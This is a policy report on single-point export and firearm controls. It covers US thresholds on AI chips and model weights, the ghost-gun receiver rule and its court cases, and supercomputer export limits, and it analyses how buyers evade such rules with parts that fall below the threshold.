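# Single-Point Controls on AI Chips and Model Weights, and Evasion Through Parts Below the Threshold

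## What a single-point control is and how a product can fall below it

A single-point control is a rule that regulates a whole technology through one component or one measured quantity and leaves the rest unregulated. United States firearms law is a familiar example. A rifle has dozens of parts, and most sell as ordinary hardware, but the Gun Control Act of 1968 treats the frame or receiver, which houses the firing mechanism, as a firearm in itself. A company that makes receivers for sale needs a federal licence and must put a serial number on each one, and a dealer must run a background check on the buyer. *Definition of “Frame or Receiver” and Identification of Firearms* (2021), a proposed rule from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), describes these duties and their history.

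US export law handles AI chips in much the same way. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports of goods with both civil and military uses, lists chips above a set performance. It measures total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a chip enters the strictest category at a TPP of 4,800, which it can reach with 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. A data-centre chip can also enter it at 1,600 if it achieves that performance with a small enough area of silicon. Before November 2026, a chip in that category needed a licence for about 40 countries, and for companies headquartered in China wherever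 they were, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). BIS has since added more countries. A chip that stays below every limit on the list can go to most buyers without a licence. The value at which a control begins to apply is called its threshold.

### Why lawmakers pick one part

Congress first tried regulating "any part or parts" of a weapon, in the Federal Firearms Act of 1938. By the 1960s, the act's critics in Congress, including Senator Dodd, had concluded that treating each small part as a weapon was impractical. The receiver was a sensible substitute because the firing parts attach to it and it can carry a permanent serial number, which lets police trace a gun they recover.

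The case for controlling AI through its hardware rests on similar grounds, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four. Large-scale training is hard to hide because it often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power. Chips are physical objects, so a seller can refuse a buyer, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to withhold. Anyone with the right equipment can measure a chip's performance. A small number of companies dominate chip design, fabrication and the most advanced lithography (the printing of circuits onto silicon), so a government has few firms to supervise.

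Chip export rules now routinely rely on measurement. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made some controlled chips eligible for export to China, after case-by-case review, if their total processing performance (TPP) is under 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is under 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an independent American laboratory to confirm these figures before shipment by testing a sample from each batch. It is hard to imagine a similar laboratory test for an algorithm.

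A single-point control is also meant to leave other parts and products unregulated, since gun owners replace barrels and stocks, and people buy graphics cards to play games. BIS exempts chips below 4,800 TPP altogether if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres. But a narrower control leaves more items just outside it that sellers and buyers can use.

### From chipmaking machine to model weights

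An AI system comes together in stages, in factories that different companies own, and a government could draw its line at any of them.

The supply chain starts with chipmaking machines, which print, deposit and etch the layers of a circuit on a silicon wafer. ASML of the Netherlands makes lithography machines, and Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan make much of the other equipment. Foundries, which manufacture chips that other companies design, run these machines. The best known foundry, TSMC in Taiwan, takes a design file from a firm such as Nvidia or AMD and produces a wafer of dies. Each die is one piece of silicon circuitry, and the processor die does the arithmetic.

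High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies mounted right beside a processor to supply data fast enough for the processor to be useful. According to a guest commentary, AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), three companies account for 97% of HBM wafer production (SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States), and HBM makes up half the production cost of an AI chip. Memory makers produce HBM separately from the processor. During packaging, the foundry or an outside packaging company (an OSAT) mounts dies and memory on a common base and tests the result.

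Packaging can change the performance value that determines whether a chip is controlled. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, explains that in a package with several dies, each die has a lower TPP than the whole. When a package has only one die, the bare die may score higher than the finished chip, because manufacturers often reduce performance during testing and packaging. Determining a die's legal status therefore requires knowing how it will be tested and packaged. Packaging also matters for memory. A stack of HBM above a certain bandwidth for its area is controlled when it ships alone, but the HBM entry does not cover memory that shares a package with a processor if the package's main function is processing. In that case, the chip's own performance determines whether it is controlled.

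Finished chips go onto circuit boards, often several to a board. Manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro build the boards into servers, adding ordinary processors, power supplies and cooling. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and some AI developers, then link thousands of servers over fast networks into a cluster that can work on one training run. A controlled chip stays controlled throughout this process. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a foreign-made chip subject to the US rules remains so inside a foreign-made board or server.

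A training run produces a set of model weights, the numbers that make up the AI model. They are stored as a file, which can be copied at almost no cost. BIS included a control on the weights of the most advanced models in its January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, but it never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it, including the weights control, in November 2026, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports.

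### Four routes around the line

A seller can stay outside a single-point control by selling a part before it reaches the stage of manufacture at which it legally counts as the controlled item. The buyer then finishes it. The standard example is the gun trade's "80% receiver", which Giffords, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, describes as a receiver left just incomplete enough for the seller to argue that it is not yet a firearm. The counterpart in computing would be a bare die that someone else packages.

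A designer can also make a sub-threshold product, a finished product whose measured value is just under the threshold. The buyer does not need to finish it but accepts somewhat less performance. The first US chip limits, of October 2022, included one on how fast chips exchange data with one another, and Nvidia then legally designed chips for China that stayed below it. According to CSET, BIS came to believe that such chips could offer nearly comparable capability for training AI models.

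Buyers can combine many small units, each below the threshold, to do the work of the controlled item. Manufacturers don't need to do anything unusual, but buyers must pay for extra chips, electricity and networking, and for the engineering that makes the chips work together. CSET suggests that US officials may have had this in mind when they extended the controls to weaker chips in 2023.

The remaining route is to remove the valuable part from a permitted product. AI Frontiers describes reports that in late 2024 and early 2025 several Taiwanese companies attached Samsung HBM loosely to very simple processors. The packages appeared to comply with the rules, and the buyer in China could easily recover the memory.

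Smugglers move a complete, above-threshold item without the required licence. This breaks the rule, whereas the four routes are attempts to stay outside it. Better enforcement can stop smuggling, but it can't stop the sale of a product that was legal all along. The distinction is not always clear. If a chip designer gives a foundry false performance figures, the product is still a controlled chip, not one below the threshold. The memory case is less clear, and AI Frontiers, which discusses it alongside smuggling, calls for BIS to investigate whether the companies knowingly broke the rules.

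A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that companies based in China and other restricted places could use controlled chips remotely by renting capacity in data centres abroad. This access doesn't depend on a product falling below a threshold, since the rented chips are above it and stay where they are. The earlier rules left much of this access unrestricted.

### When evasion pays

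Whether anyone bothers with these routes is largely a matter of cost. Let *F* be the cost of the finishing step, *L* the loss in performance expressed in money, *P* the expected penalty (the chance of punishment times its size), and *V* the value of having the controlled item, after subtracting what the uncontrolled parts cost. Evasion pays when

*F* + *L* + *P* < *V*.

In an invented example, a controlled chip would be worth $50,000 to a company that cannot get a licence. The company can buy uncontrolled parts for $20,000, so *V* is $30,000. Finishing them costs $6,000 per chip. The finished chip runs 20% slower than the controlled one, which the company counts as a $10,000 loss. The company also estimates a 5% chance of a $100,000 fine, an expected penalty of $5,000. These three costs total $21,000, so the company gains $9,000 on each chip.

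Suppose the regulator lowers the threshold, so that the best available parts give a chip that is 40% slower. *L* doubles to $20,000, the costs reach $31,000, and the company gives up. It would also give up if the regulator left the threshold alone and raised the chance of a fine to 15%. But if the finishing step is lawful, *P* is zero, so the company's costs are $26,000 even with the slower chip, and it goes ahead. The distinction from smuggling therefore matters in practice, because a regulator has no penalty to raise against a lawful route unless the law changes.

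The finishing cost and *V* are less fixed than they look in the example. The finishing cost depends on volume. If $6,000 is each chip's share of a $60 million packaging line that makes 10,000 chips, making 100,000 chips lowers that share to $600. *V* depends on the buyer. A government that wants its own AI industry may value the chips far above any market price, in which case a moderate *F* or *L* will probably not deter it.

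### What a regulator can do in reply

The most direct response is to lower the threshold, which raises *L* for anyone who designs to the limit. In October 2023 BIS added a lower threshold of 1,600 TPP to its rules for data-centre chips. CSET points out that on its own this would have caught discontinued data-centre chips and consumer gaming chips that the government did not want to control. BIS therefore paired it with a second measure, performance density, which separates newer chips from older ones. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's advanced logic dies. Each cut to the threshold brings more ordinary trade under the rule unless another test excludes it.

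An aggregation rule adds up small units and applies the threshold to the total. US chip rules have done this up to the level of the circuit board since 2022, so several weak chips on one board count as one strong one. The rule that BIS issued in November 2026 goes much further. It sets a limit of 12 million TPP on the remote computing that data centres may supply without a licence to companies based in China and other restricted countries, and it counts sites that operate as a single pool together. Twelve million TPP is roughly the power of 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The regulator depends on operators' records to find the total for a group of data centres, whereas an engineer can work out a board's total from the board itself.

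A regulator can address unfinished parts by testing how readily someone could finish them. ATF adopted such a test for gun parts in 2022, weighing factors such as time, expertise, equipment and expense. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the rule against the claim that it exceeded the statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). But the test's flexibility also makes it legally vulnerable. In August 2026 a federal judge in Texas found it unconstitutionally vague and blocked it for the plaintiffs, according to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally...* (2026).

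To cover unfinished chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes that an advanced logic chip exported by a foundry or packaging company is a controlled data-centre chip. The company can rebut this if, for example, an approved designer attests to the chip's performance, or an eligible packager attests that the finished package will have fewer than 30 billion transistors. This approach uses a number where the gun rule relies on judgement, and the manufacturer bears the burden of proof. The November 2026 rule narrowed these options for rebuttal for designers with ties to certain countries.

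Finally, control of use makes the licence depend on what the buyer does with the item. The broadest form, the catch-all control, requires a licence even for an unlisted item when the exporter knows or suspects a forbidden use. The data-centre limit of November 2026 is both an aggregation rule and a control of use. It applies to listed chips anywhere in the world and can take effect years after delivery if a data centre changes its customers. Control of use is limited by what the exporter knows. BIS has tried to address this by requiring exporters to obtain information about a data centre's checks on its customers, and Holland & Knight read the rule as presuming knowledge if the data centre will not supply that information.

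### The kinds of evidence

The evidence on how well any of this works is uneven. Court rulings on firearms show how far a legal definition can stretch, and police data count only the homemade guns that officers recover. Case histories of supercomputers, nuclear equipment and drug precursors show how buyers and regulators adapted to each other over many years, though in markets that differ from the one for chips. The evidence on sub-threshold chips is unusually direct, because anyone can compare the published specifications with the published limits. Press and legal reports of diverted dies and memory can establish that a route worked at least once, but seldom how much went through it. Trade records give the volumes of machines and spare parts traded, but not what factories did with them. Engineering measurements and training experiments come closest to quantifying *L*, the performance a buyer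 gives up by using many weaker chips. For model weights, experiments can test how much of a model's ability someone can reproduce without having the file.

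## Firearms: court rulings and police data on unfinished receivers

The American rule on gun receivers is more than 50 years old. Making a receiver at home has become far cheaper since then, and court rulings and police data record much of what followed.

### The 1968 definition

The Gun Control Act of 1968 defines "firearm" in four ways, two of which matter for unfinished parts. Subsection (A) covers any weapon that fires a projectile by means of an explosive, is designed to do so, or can readily be converted to do so. It expressly includes starter guns, which fire blanks. Subsection (B) covers the frame or receiver of such a weapon. "Frame" is the usual word for a handgun and "receiver" for a rifle. The other two subsections cover silencers and destructive devices such as grenades. A trigger, barrel, stock or magazine on its own is not a firearm under the Act.

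For decades this was enough. The majority opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) quotes ATF's explanation that in 1968 milling equipment, materials and designs cost too much for individuals to make guns practically or reliably. A person barred from owning a gun could buy every part except the receiver, but making a receiver took a machine shop. The finishing cost, *F* in the inequality given earlier, was so high that few people would pay it.

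### Kits and unfinished receivers

Reinforced polymers, 3D printers and other new technologies brought *F* down. Companies began to sell the "80% receivers" described earlier, either alone or in kits with the gun's other parts. Some sellers said these products were not firearms and ignored the duties that come with selling firearms. The kits appealed to both hobbyists and criminals. The finished weapons became known as ghost guns because they have no serial numbers, so police cannot trace them. ATF calls them privately made firearms.

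Some kits lack essential parts and require real skill, unusual equipment and a lot of time to complete. Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit was at the other extreme and contained everything needed to build a semi-automatic pistol. ATF gave one to a person who had never seen the kit, and that person used common tools and instructions from public YouTube videos to build a working gun in 21 minutes.

Buyers of such kits lost little in performance, so *L* was small too. Most also faced no penalty, since federal law generally allows people to make a gun for their own use. A person with a felony conviction still committed a crime by possessing the finished gun, but the seller had no duty to identify the buyer.

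For decades, ATF examined samples that manufacturers sent in, compared each with a finished gun, and classified some incomplete frames and receivers as firearms. It considered only the part and ignored any tools or instructions that came with it. Manufacturers could therefore learn roughly how much work to leave undone to avoid that classification.

### Receivers in two parts

Many guns also had no part that fit the old definition, a weakness unrelated to evasion. In 1968 ATF's predecessor described the frame or receiver as the part that houses the hammer, the bolt or breechblock, and the firing mechanism, and that usually takes the barrel at its front end. The AR-15, the most popular rifle in America, splits these parts between a lower receiver, which holds the hammer and trigger, and an upper receiver, which holds the bolt and takes the barrel. ATF had always treated the lower half as the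 receiver, but neither half fits the definition.

Defence lawyers noticed that the AR-15 lower receiver did not meet ATF's own definition of a frame or receiver. In *United States v. Jimenez* (2016), a federal judge in California dismissed a charge on that ground, and a judge in Ohio did the same in *United States v. Rowold* (2019). In *United States v. Roh*, prosecutors accused a California man of manufacturing without a licence. The judge indicated in 2019 that he would reject their reading of the definition, and prosecutors made a deal that avoided a final ruling on it. ATF warned in its 2021 proposal that if other courts followed this reasoning, as many as 90% of the guns in the country might have no regulated frame or receiver.

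The AR-15's split receiver is older than the Gun Control Act, so it was not designed to evade the act. The regulator had described the controlled part as it appeared in some guns, but manufacturers sold millions of guns that worked differently. The control kept working in practice because the industry continued to put serial numbers on lower receivers and few defendants raised the mismatch.

ATF fixed this part of the definition in a 2022 rule. A frame or receiver no longer has to house all the key components, and the rule confirms that the lower receiver is the regulated part of an AR-15. The plaintiffs in *VanDerStok* did not challenge this change.

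### The 2022 rule and its "readily" test

The more contested part of the 2022 rule concerns unfinished goods. ATF declared that a kit is a firearm if its maker designed it to become a working gun or if someone may "readily" complete it, and applied the same test to partly complete frames and receivers. TechSpot lists eight factors that ATF considers: time, ease, expertise, equipment, expense, the availability of other parts, the scope of the work and its feasibility. The list is open-ended and the rule doesn't weight the factors, so in effect ATF estimates *F* separately for each product.

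ATF may also consider whatever the seller supplies with the part, such as templates, tools, instructions and marketing materials. This was new, and it lets the agency consider how hard it will be for the buyer to finish the part. But it also means that the same part can be a firearm when sold with some of these items and not when sold without them.

The rule covers an object only once it is "clearly identifiable" as an unfinished part of a weapon, so it excludes a raw casting, forging, printing or unmachined body. Without this limit, a dealer in metal blocks might need a firearms licence. But a seller can also use the limit to avoid the rule by selling the item at an earlier stage of manufacture, which leaves the buyer more work to do.

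A product that meets the test can still be sold, but its seller has the same duties as for any other gun, including keeping a record of each sale. People may still make guns at home for personal use, and under federal law they generally don't have to put serial numbers on them.

### *Bondi v. VanDerStok*

Gun-rights groups, kit makers and individual owners sued before the rule took effect, arguing that the Gun Control Act does not cover kits or unfinished receivers, however close to completion. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, agreed. On 26 March 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that judgment by seven votes to two.

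Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, considered kits first. To qualify under subsection (A), a kit must be a "weapon" and must be able to fire, be designed to fire or be readily convertible to fire. Gorsuch applied both requirements to the Polymer80 kit and gave three reasons for calling it a weapon.

One reason was that words for things people make, which linguists call artifact nouns, often describe unfinished objects when their purpose is plain. An author may call her manuscript a novel, and a person may call a boxed IKEA kit a table before assembling it. Similarly, a rifle that its owner has taken apart for cleaning is still a weapon.

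Gorsuch then compared the Polymer80 kit to a starter gun, which the act counts as a weapon although it fires only blanks until someone converts it. An earlier court had found that a person without special knowledge could do this in less than an hour with ordinary tools. Completing the kit took no more time or skill, so it was both a weapon and "readily" convertible. Finally, he reasoned that if Congress had meant to cover only guns that already work, it would not have included weapons "designed" to fire or "readily" convertible.

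Subsection (B) was harder for the government because it refers only to "the frame or receiver" and does not mention conversion. Gorsuch again relied on artifact nouns. He also pointed to another section of the act, which requires a serial number on the frame or receiver of every firearm, including silencers and incomplete weapons that have no ordinary frame. Congress had evidently used the phrase loosely there. Finally, he thought that a concession by the challengers at oral argument "all but gives the game away": they did not object to ATF's earlier practice, which already covered some unfinished receivers.

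The holding is narrower than the result suggests because the plaintiffs brought a facial challenge, which attacks a rule as a whole rather than its use against a particular product. The majority assumed that such a challenge fails if the rule is valid for at least some products, and it found the rule valid for the Polymer80 kit and frame. Some kits will be too incomplete to count as weapons, but there is no exact cutoff. Gorsuch compared the problem to deciding when a heap of sand stops being a heap as grains are removed. He left those kits for later cases, along with the question of whether ATF may consider tools and instructions at all.

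In dissent, Justice Thomas disputed both the majority's reading of the statute and its standard for facial challenges. He noted that Congress had added broadening language for weapons, silencers and destructive devices but not for frames and receivers, and he took the omission as deliberate. ATF had told a court the same thing as recently as 2021. Thomas included a picture of two equally unfinished receivers, one of which the rule treated as a firearm because it came with a guide and drill bits. He also thought the standard for facial challenges would save almost any regulation. Under that standard, he argued, an agency could extend a statutory definition of motorcycles to every motor vehicle, and the regulation would survive because some motor vehicles are motorcycles.

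Thomas also worried about the AR-15. A separate statute restricts machine guns, including their receivers. He argued that if a part counts as whatever someone can readily turn it into, the owners of millions of semi-automatic rifles might be felons, because people can convert those rifles to automatic fire. The majority replied that the two statutes use different language to address different problems, and it noted the government's assurance that AR-15 receivers do not qualify as machine gun receivers.

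Justice Alito's dissent is more limited. He agreed that the act covers the Polymer80 kit and frame, and he would have joined the majority if he had been sure it was using the right standard, an issue the parties had barely argued. So eight of the nine justices accepted that the 1968 act can cover a nearly finished product. They did not agree on how finished the product must be, and the majority did not try to draw that line.

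Two concurring opinions consider people whose products are close to the legal threshold. Justice Kavanaugh noted that a seller breaks the licensing and serial-number rules only by acting "willfully", which means knowing that the conduct is unlawful. The background-check offence does not require that knowledge, so he thought sellers might not have fair notice that they were breaking the law. Justice Sotomayor was less concerned, because manufacturers can send a product to ATF and ask whether it is regulated.

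### The rule in late 2026

The rule has been in force for most of the time since it took effect. According to a list of court orders kept by the Firearms Policy Coalition, one of the plaintiffs, Texas judge Reed O'Connor vacated the rule in June 2023, and the Supreme Court restored it in August while the appeal went on. Four justices opposed restoring it, including Gorsuch and Kavanaugh, who later voted to uphold the rule. In October 2023 the Court also lifted a narrower order O'Connor had issued for particular sellers.

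The definition also remained in place after the change of president. In April 2026 a Justice Department lawyer wrote that the government had decided to keep it, according to The Western Journal's *Trump DOJ Keeps Biden-Era Gun Rule*. Gun-rights groups had expected repeal and felt betrayed.

The case then went back to O'Connor on constitutional questions that the Supreme Court had not considered. On 17 August 2026 he ruled against the government on two grounds. He held that the rule is too vague to satisfy the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, because a reader cannot tell when a block of metal being made into a gun becomes subject to the law. He also held that the rule violates the Second Amendment, which protects the right to keep and bear arms. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required the government to justify a gun law by pointing to similar laws in American history. The government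 cited colonial rules on testing barrels and storing gunpowder, but O'Connor found that those rules were meant to prevent accidents, not to trace guns.

The judge's order is much narrower than his reasoning. It protects only Defense Distributed, a Texas company, and the Second Amendment Foundation with its current and future members, and it covers only four of the company's products (Josh C, *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era 'Ghost Gun' Rule Unconstitutional*). Everyone else must still obey the rule (Clements, 2026, *Federal judge strikes down Biden-era 'ghost gun' restrictions*). Because the foundation accepts new members, more people could lawfully buy those four products without a background check.

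Four days later, a federal appeals court in San Francisco threw out a lawsuit by California and Giffords, who thought ATF's rule was too lenient on unfinished receivers for AR-15-type rifles (Stempel, 2026, *US appeals court throws out California, Giffords 'ghost guns' challenge*). The judges found that the plaintiffs had not shown that the rule's treatment of these parts harmed them, so the rule remained unchanged.

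In September 2026 a federal judge held that Delaware's ban on unfinished frames and receivers violates the Second Amendment. She reasoned that a gun needs a frame or receiver to work, so these parts are "arms". Delaware has asked her to reconsider, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Gun-Rights Group Asks Judge To Stick With Ruling That Tossed ‘Ghost Gun’*. The state argues that requiring a serial number on a homemade gun is at most a small burden.

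The Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Deare*, decided on 19 November 2026, may be the most far-reaching of these cases, although it does not involve kits. A man convicted of conspiring to deal in guns without a licence argued that the licensing requirement is unconstitutional. The court held that the Second Amendment covers gun sales, but it did not strike the requirement down. It sent the case back for the lower court to consider whether history supports the requirement. The receiver rule operates through licensed dealers, so if the licensing requirement fell, a better definition of "receiver" would be of little use.

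### The case against the controls

Opponents of the rule see home gunmaking as an old and lawful American practice. *SCOTUS Statutory Ruling Not the Final Word on Biden-Era “Frame or Receiver” Rule* (2026), from NRA-ILA, the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, argues that ATF stretched the law beyond what Congress enacted. On the point about tradition, O'Connor, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Federal judge strikes down ATF 'ghost gun' rule for 3D printed parts*, relied on scholarship that found no restrictions on making arms for personal use in America in the seventeenth, eighteenth or nineteenth centuries. On this view, restricting the parts would leave little of the right to make a gun.

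They also object that people cannot know what is legal. The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Motion in Case Challenging ATF's Frame and Receiver Rule* (2026) describes the parts as nonfunctional objects that are not firearms until someone does more manufacturing work. If the law covers the parts before that work is done, an owner has to predict how an official will weigh eight factors and risks prison for guessing wrong. Justice Kavanaugh, who voted to uphold the rule, accepted that the line is not entirely clear.

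Supporters reply that the rule leaves home gunmaking alone and regulates commercial sales. In The Daily Record's *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, judge rules* (2026), Eric Tirschwell of Everytown Law, a gun-control group, says that nobody has a constitutional right to buy an untraceable kit without a background check. That describes the rule fairly but does not answer the objection that it is vague. A fixed list of parts, or a fixed number of hours of work, would give better notice, but manufacturers would then also know exactly what they could sell without falling under the rule.

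The remaining objection is that ghost guns are a small part of crime. PJ Media's *Judge Rules Biden ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional* (2026), an opinion piece, cites a 2024 figure from Forbes and Everytown that ghost guns made up about 1.5% of the guns recovered at crime scenes in more than 30 cities. It argues that the real purpose of serial numbers is to surveil gun owners. It also reasonably asks how many of the ghost guns that police seized were connected with another crime, and how many police took only because they had no serial number. The official figures do not show this.

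### What the tracing figures can and cannot show

When police recover a gun, they can ask ATF to trace it from the manufacturer to the first retail buyer. They submitted about 1,600 suspected ghost guns for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021, nearly twelve times as many. ATF counted about 45,240 from 2016 to 2021, over 40% of them in 2021.

The numbers kept rising after that, but more slowly, to about 25,800 in 2022 and 27,500 in 2023, according to ATF. The rule took effect in August 2022. After a more than tenfold rise in four years, growth of about 7% in 2023 is what one would expect if the rule had slowed sales but older kits were still in circulation. The Justice Department has also reported that the numbers flattened or fell in several large cities, including New York and Los Angeles.

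The slowdown has other possible explanations. Several states had passed their own laws by then, and cities were suing the sellers. Los Angeles won a $5 million settlement from Polymer80 and its founders in 2023, and the company shut down the following year. Gun violence also fell after surging in 2020 and 2021, which would have reduced the number of guns of every kind that police recovered. The national count is not enough to separate these causes.

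The count also depends on what police choose to report. Tracing a gun without a serial number almost never leads to its owner, so an officer has little reason to submit one for tracing. Once ghost guns became a political issue, more departments probably learned to recognise and report them. Increased reporting would then explain some of the rise before 2022, though it is unlikely to explain all of a twelvefold increase. ATF's figures are for "suspected" ghost guns, and can mistakenly include guns whose serial numbers have been filed off.

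Ghost guns make up a small share of trace requests, even though the totals look large. PJ Media compares 19,000 ghost guns with 620,000 trace requests in 2022, or about 3%. However, the Supreme Court's opinion gives the 19,000 figure for 2021, and using ATF's count for 2022 makes the share about 4%. Police do not trace every gun they recover, and the guns they trace are not a random sample, so these percentages do not reliably estimate the share of crimes that involve a ghost gun.

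The data also cannot show what the owners would have done without a kit. A buyer who could not pass a background check might have bought a stolen gun or asked a friend to buy one from a dealer. If most would have done so, the kits changed which guns criminals carried much more than how many criminals had guns. The kits would still have done some harm, because a ghost gun usually doesn't give investigators the lead that a serial number on a stolen gun would. But they could have had almost no effect on shootings, and a rise in traces would look the same either way.

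Comparing states is a better test in principle, though an imperfect one. More than a dozen have passed their own ghost gun laws, in different years, so a researcher could compare the change in shootings and gun recoveries after each law with the change over the same period in states without one. But kits cross state lines by post, states that regulate ghost guns often tighten other gun laws at about the same time, and police in those states may search harder for guns without serial numbers. The federal rule then applied to sellers in every state from the same day, which left no fully unaffected state for comparison.

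The figures support a narrower conclusion about the receiver rule itself. For almost fifty years, few people bypassed it by making their own guns. Within about five years of cheap, easy-to-use kits reaching a wide market, police were recovering thousands of untraceable guns a year. The legal definition hardly changed in that time, but the cost of finishing a receiver fell.

### Countries that control several parts

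Many governments have always controlled more than the receiver. The European Union's firearms directive lists the barrel, frame, receiver, slide, cylinder, and bolt or breech block as "essential components". Where a gun has both an upper and a lower receiver, the directive covers both, which avoids the problem that arose in the AR-15 prosecutions. British law controls a similar set of pressure-bearing parts along with the frame or receiver. Canada moved in the same direction in 2023, when Parliament began requiring a licence to acquire a barrel or a handgun slide.

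Controlling more parts makes evasion harder. An American with an unfinished receiver can order every other part by post, while a European has to find an illegal source for several other parts or make them, which is difficult. The longer list also creates more routine paperwork for governments and gun owners, because hunters and sport shooters replace barrels far more often than receivers.

Listing more parts in the law doesn't by itself solve the problem of unfinished ones. British law covers a component only if it can be used in a gun, so it leaves open the question disputed in the United States of when an unfinished piece becomes a part. The EU addressed this gap for imports in a regulation adopted in December 2024, which will let only licensed dealers and brokers import semi-finished firearms and components.

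3D printing weakens both approaches because it can remove the seller. The 2022 American rule regulates companies that sell parts, so it does not cover a person who downloads a file and prints a frame at home. European lists of components have the same gap. In 2020 a designer in Germany published plans, intended for European users, for a semi-automatic gun that uses no commercially regulated parts. Police have since found copies of the gun in several countries, and rebels in Myanmar have used them in combat. These cases show that a determined person can evade even a long list of parts, though they do not show how many people have tried.

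The legal risk still differs greatly between Europe and the United States. In most of Europe, making a gun without a licence is a serious crime whatever parts are used, and buyers generally need a permit for ammunition too. Someone who prints a gun at home there avoids the check at the point of sale but still risks the penalty, *P*. In the United States, making a gun without a licence is legal under federal law for most adults, so a part-based control has less legal deterrent to back it up when people make the part instead of buying it.

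The American states of California, Colorado, New York and Washington are now moving to restrict 3D printers themselves, according to Tom's Hardware, and some printer manufacturers and file-sharing platforms already use AI to detect gun designs. Hobbyists complain that such software may block harmless parts that resemble guns, and that small manufacturers and open-source projects cannot afford to comply. Because printers are general-purpose machines, restricting them affects many more people with no interest in guns than restricting receivers did.

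## Other dual-use goods: case histories of supercomputers, nuclear equipment and drug precursors

Governments have also used single-point controls on other dual-use goods, which have both civil and harmful uses. Supercomputers, nuclear equipment and the chemicals used to make fentanyl have been controlled for long enough to trace how buyers and regulators responded to each other over several rounds.

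### Supercomputers

In the 1980s a supercomputer was a single, very expensive machine, and American companies made nearly all of them. The US government worried about buyers who wanted them for designing nuclear weapons and other military work. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main producers, agreed to coordinate their sales to other countries (McLoughlin and Fergusson, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, 2006).

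The controlled quantity was millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which engineers calculated from a computer's design. From 1992 the US Commerce Department counted anything of 195 MTOPS or more as a supercomputer. In February 1994 it raised the figure to 1,500, in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994). Two years later it sorted countries into four tiers. China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel were in the third, where the limit at first depended on whether the buyer was civilian or military. Successive presidents then raised the limits for that tier:

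| Date | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

Most of these increases followed improvements in ordinary processors. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market chip was rated between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, and the industry expected a 6,100-MTOPS chip within months. Eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS were due in early 2001, so the government set the limit at 28,000. By 2004 a new desktop computer was rated at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, and under the 1996 limit many desktops would have needed a licence for export to a civilian customer in Beijing.

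Some buyers broke the rules. After Washington refused to approve computers for Russian nuclear work, Russia obtained 16 IBM machines and installed them at the laboratory that had designed the Soviet hydrogen bomb. A Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a Chinese military research institute without a licence. Congress responded to such reports by tightening the controls in November 1997, according to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997). Exporters now had to notify the Commerce Department before selling a machine above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country, and the Defense, Energy and State Departments could each force a licence application by objecting within ten days.

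None of this affected buyers who linked many uncontrolled computers together. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined this problem in *Export Controls* (2000). Engineers had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit then in force, from parts that anyone could buy. Clemson University in South Carolina and a research centre in India, a third-tier country, each had such a cluster. The Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory had warned that ignoring clustering "leads to a false sense of security". GAO concluded that controlling individual machines was ineffective.

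GAO also described a simpler route, similar to the unfinished receiver. An exporter could ship a computer with four processor slots but only one processor installed, and its rating would probably be low enough to avoid a licence. The customer could then buy and install three more uncontrolled processors. One proposal was to rate each computer by its maximum performance with every slot full. Critics answered that customers could still link computers together after delivery or fit faster chips later.

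Officials disagreed about how good the clusters were. Experts at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build, because staff without a manufacturer's software had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. An October 2001 Defense Department analysis found that clusters did not match stand-alone machines, while the State Department held that clustering had made the control unworkable. A later GAO report, also titled *Export Controls* (2002), criticised raising the threshold to 190,000 MTOPS, partly because it would let countries buy computers they had struggled to build.

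That seems to conflict with GAO's 2000 finding, but both can be true because clusters do well on work that divides into nearly independent pieces and badly when the processors must constantly exchange data. The lost performance, *L* in the earlier inequality, was therefore small for some military problems and large for others. A single rating could not reflect this difference, and the same problem applies to today's clusters of weaker AI chips.

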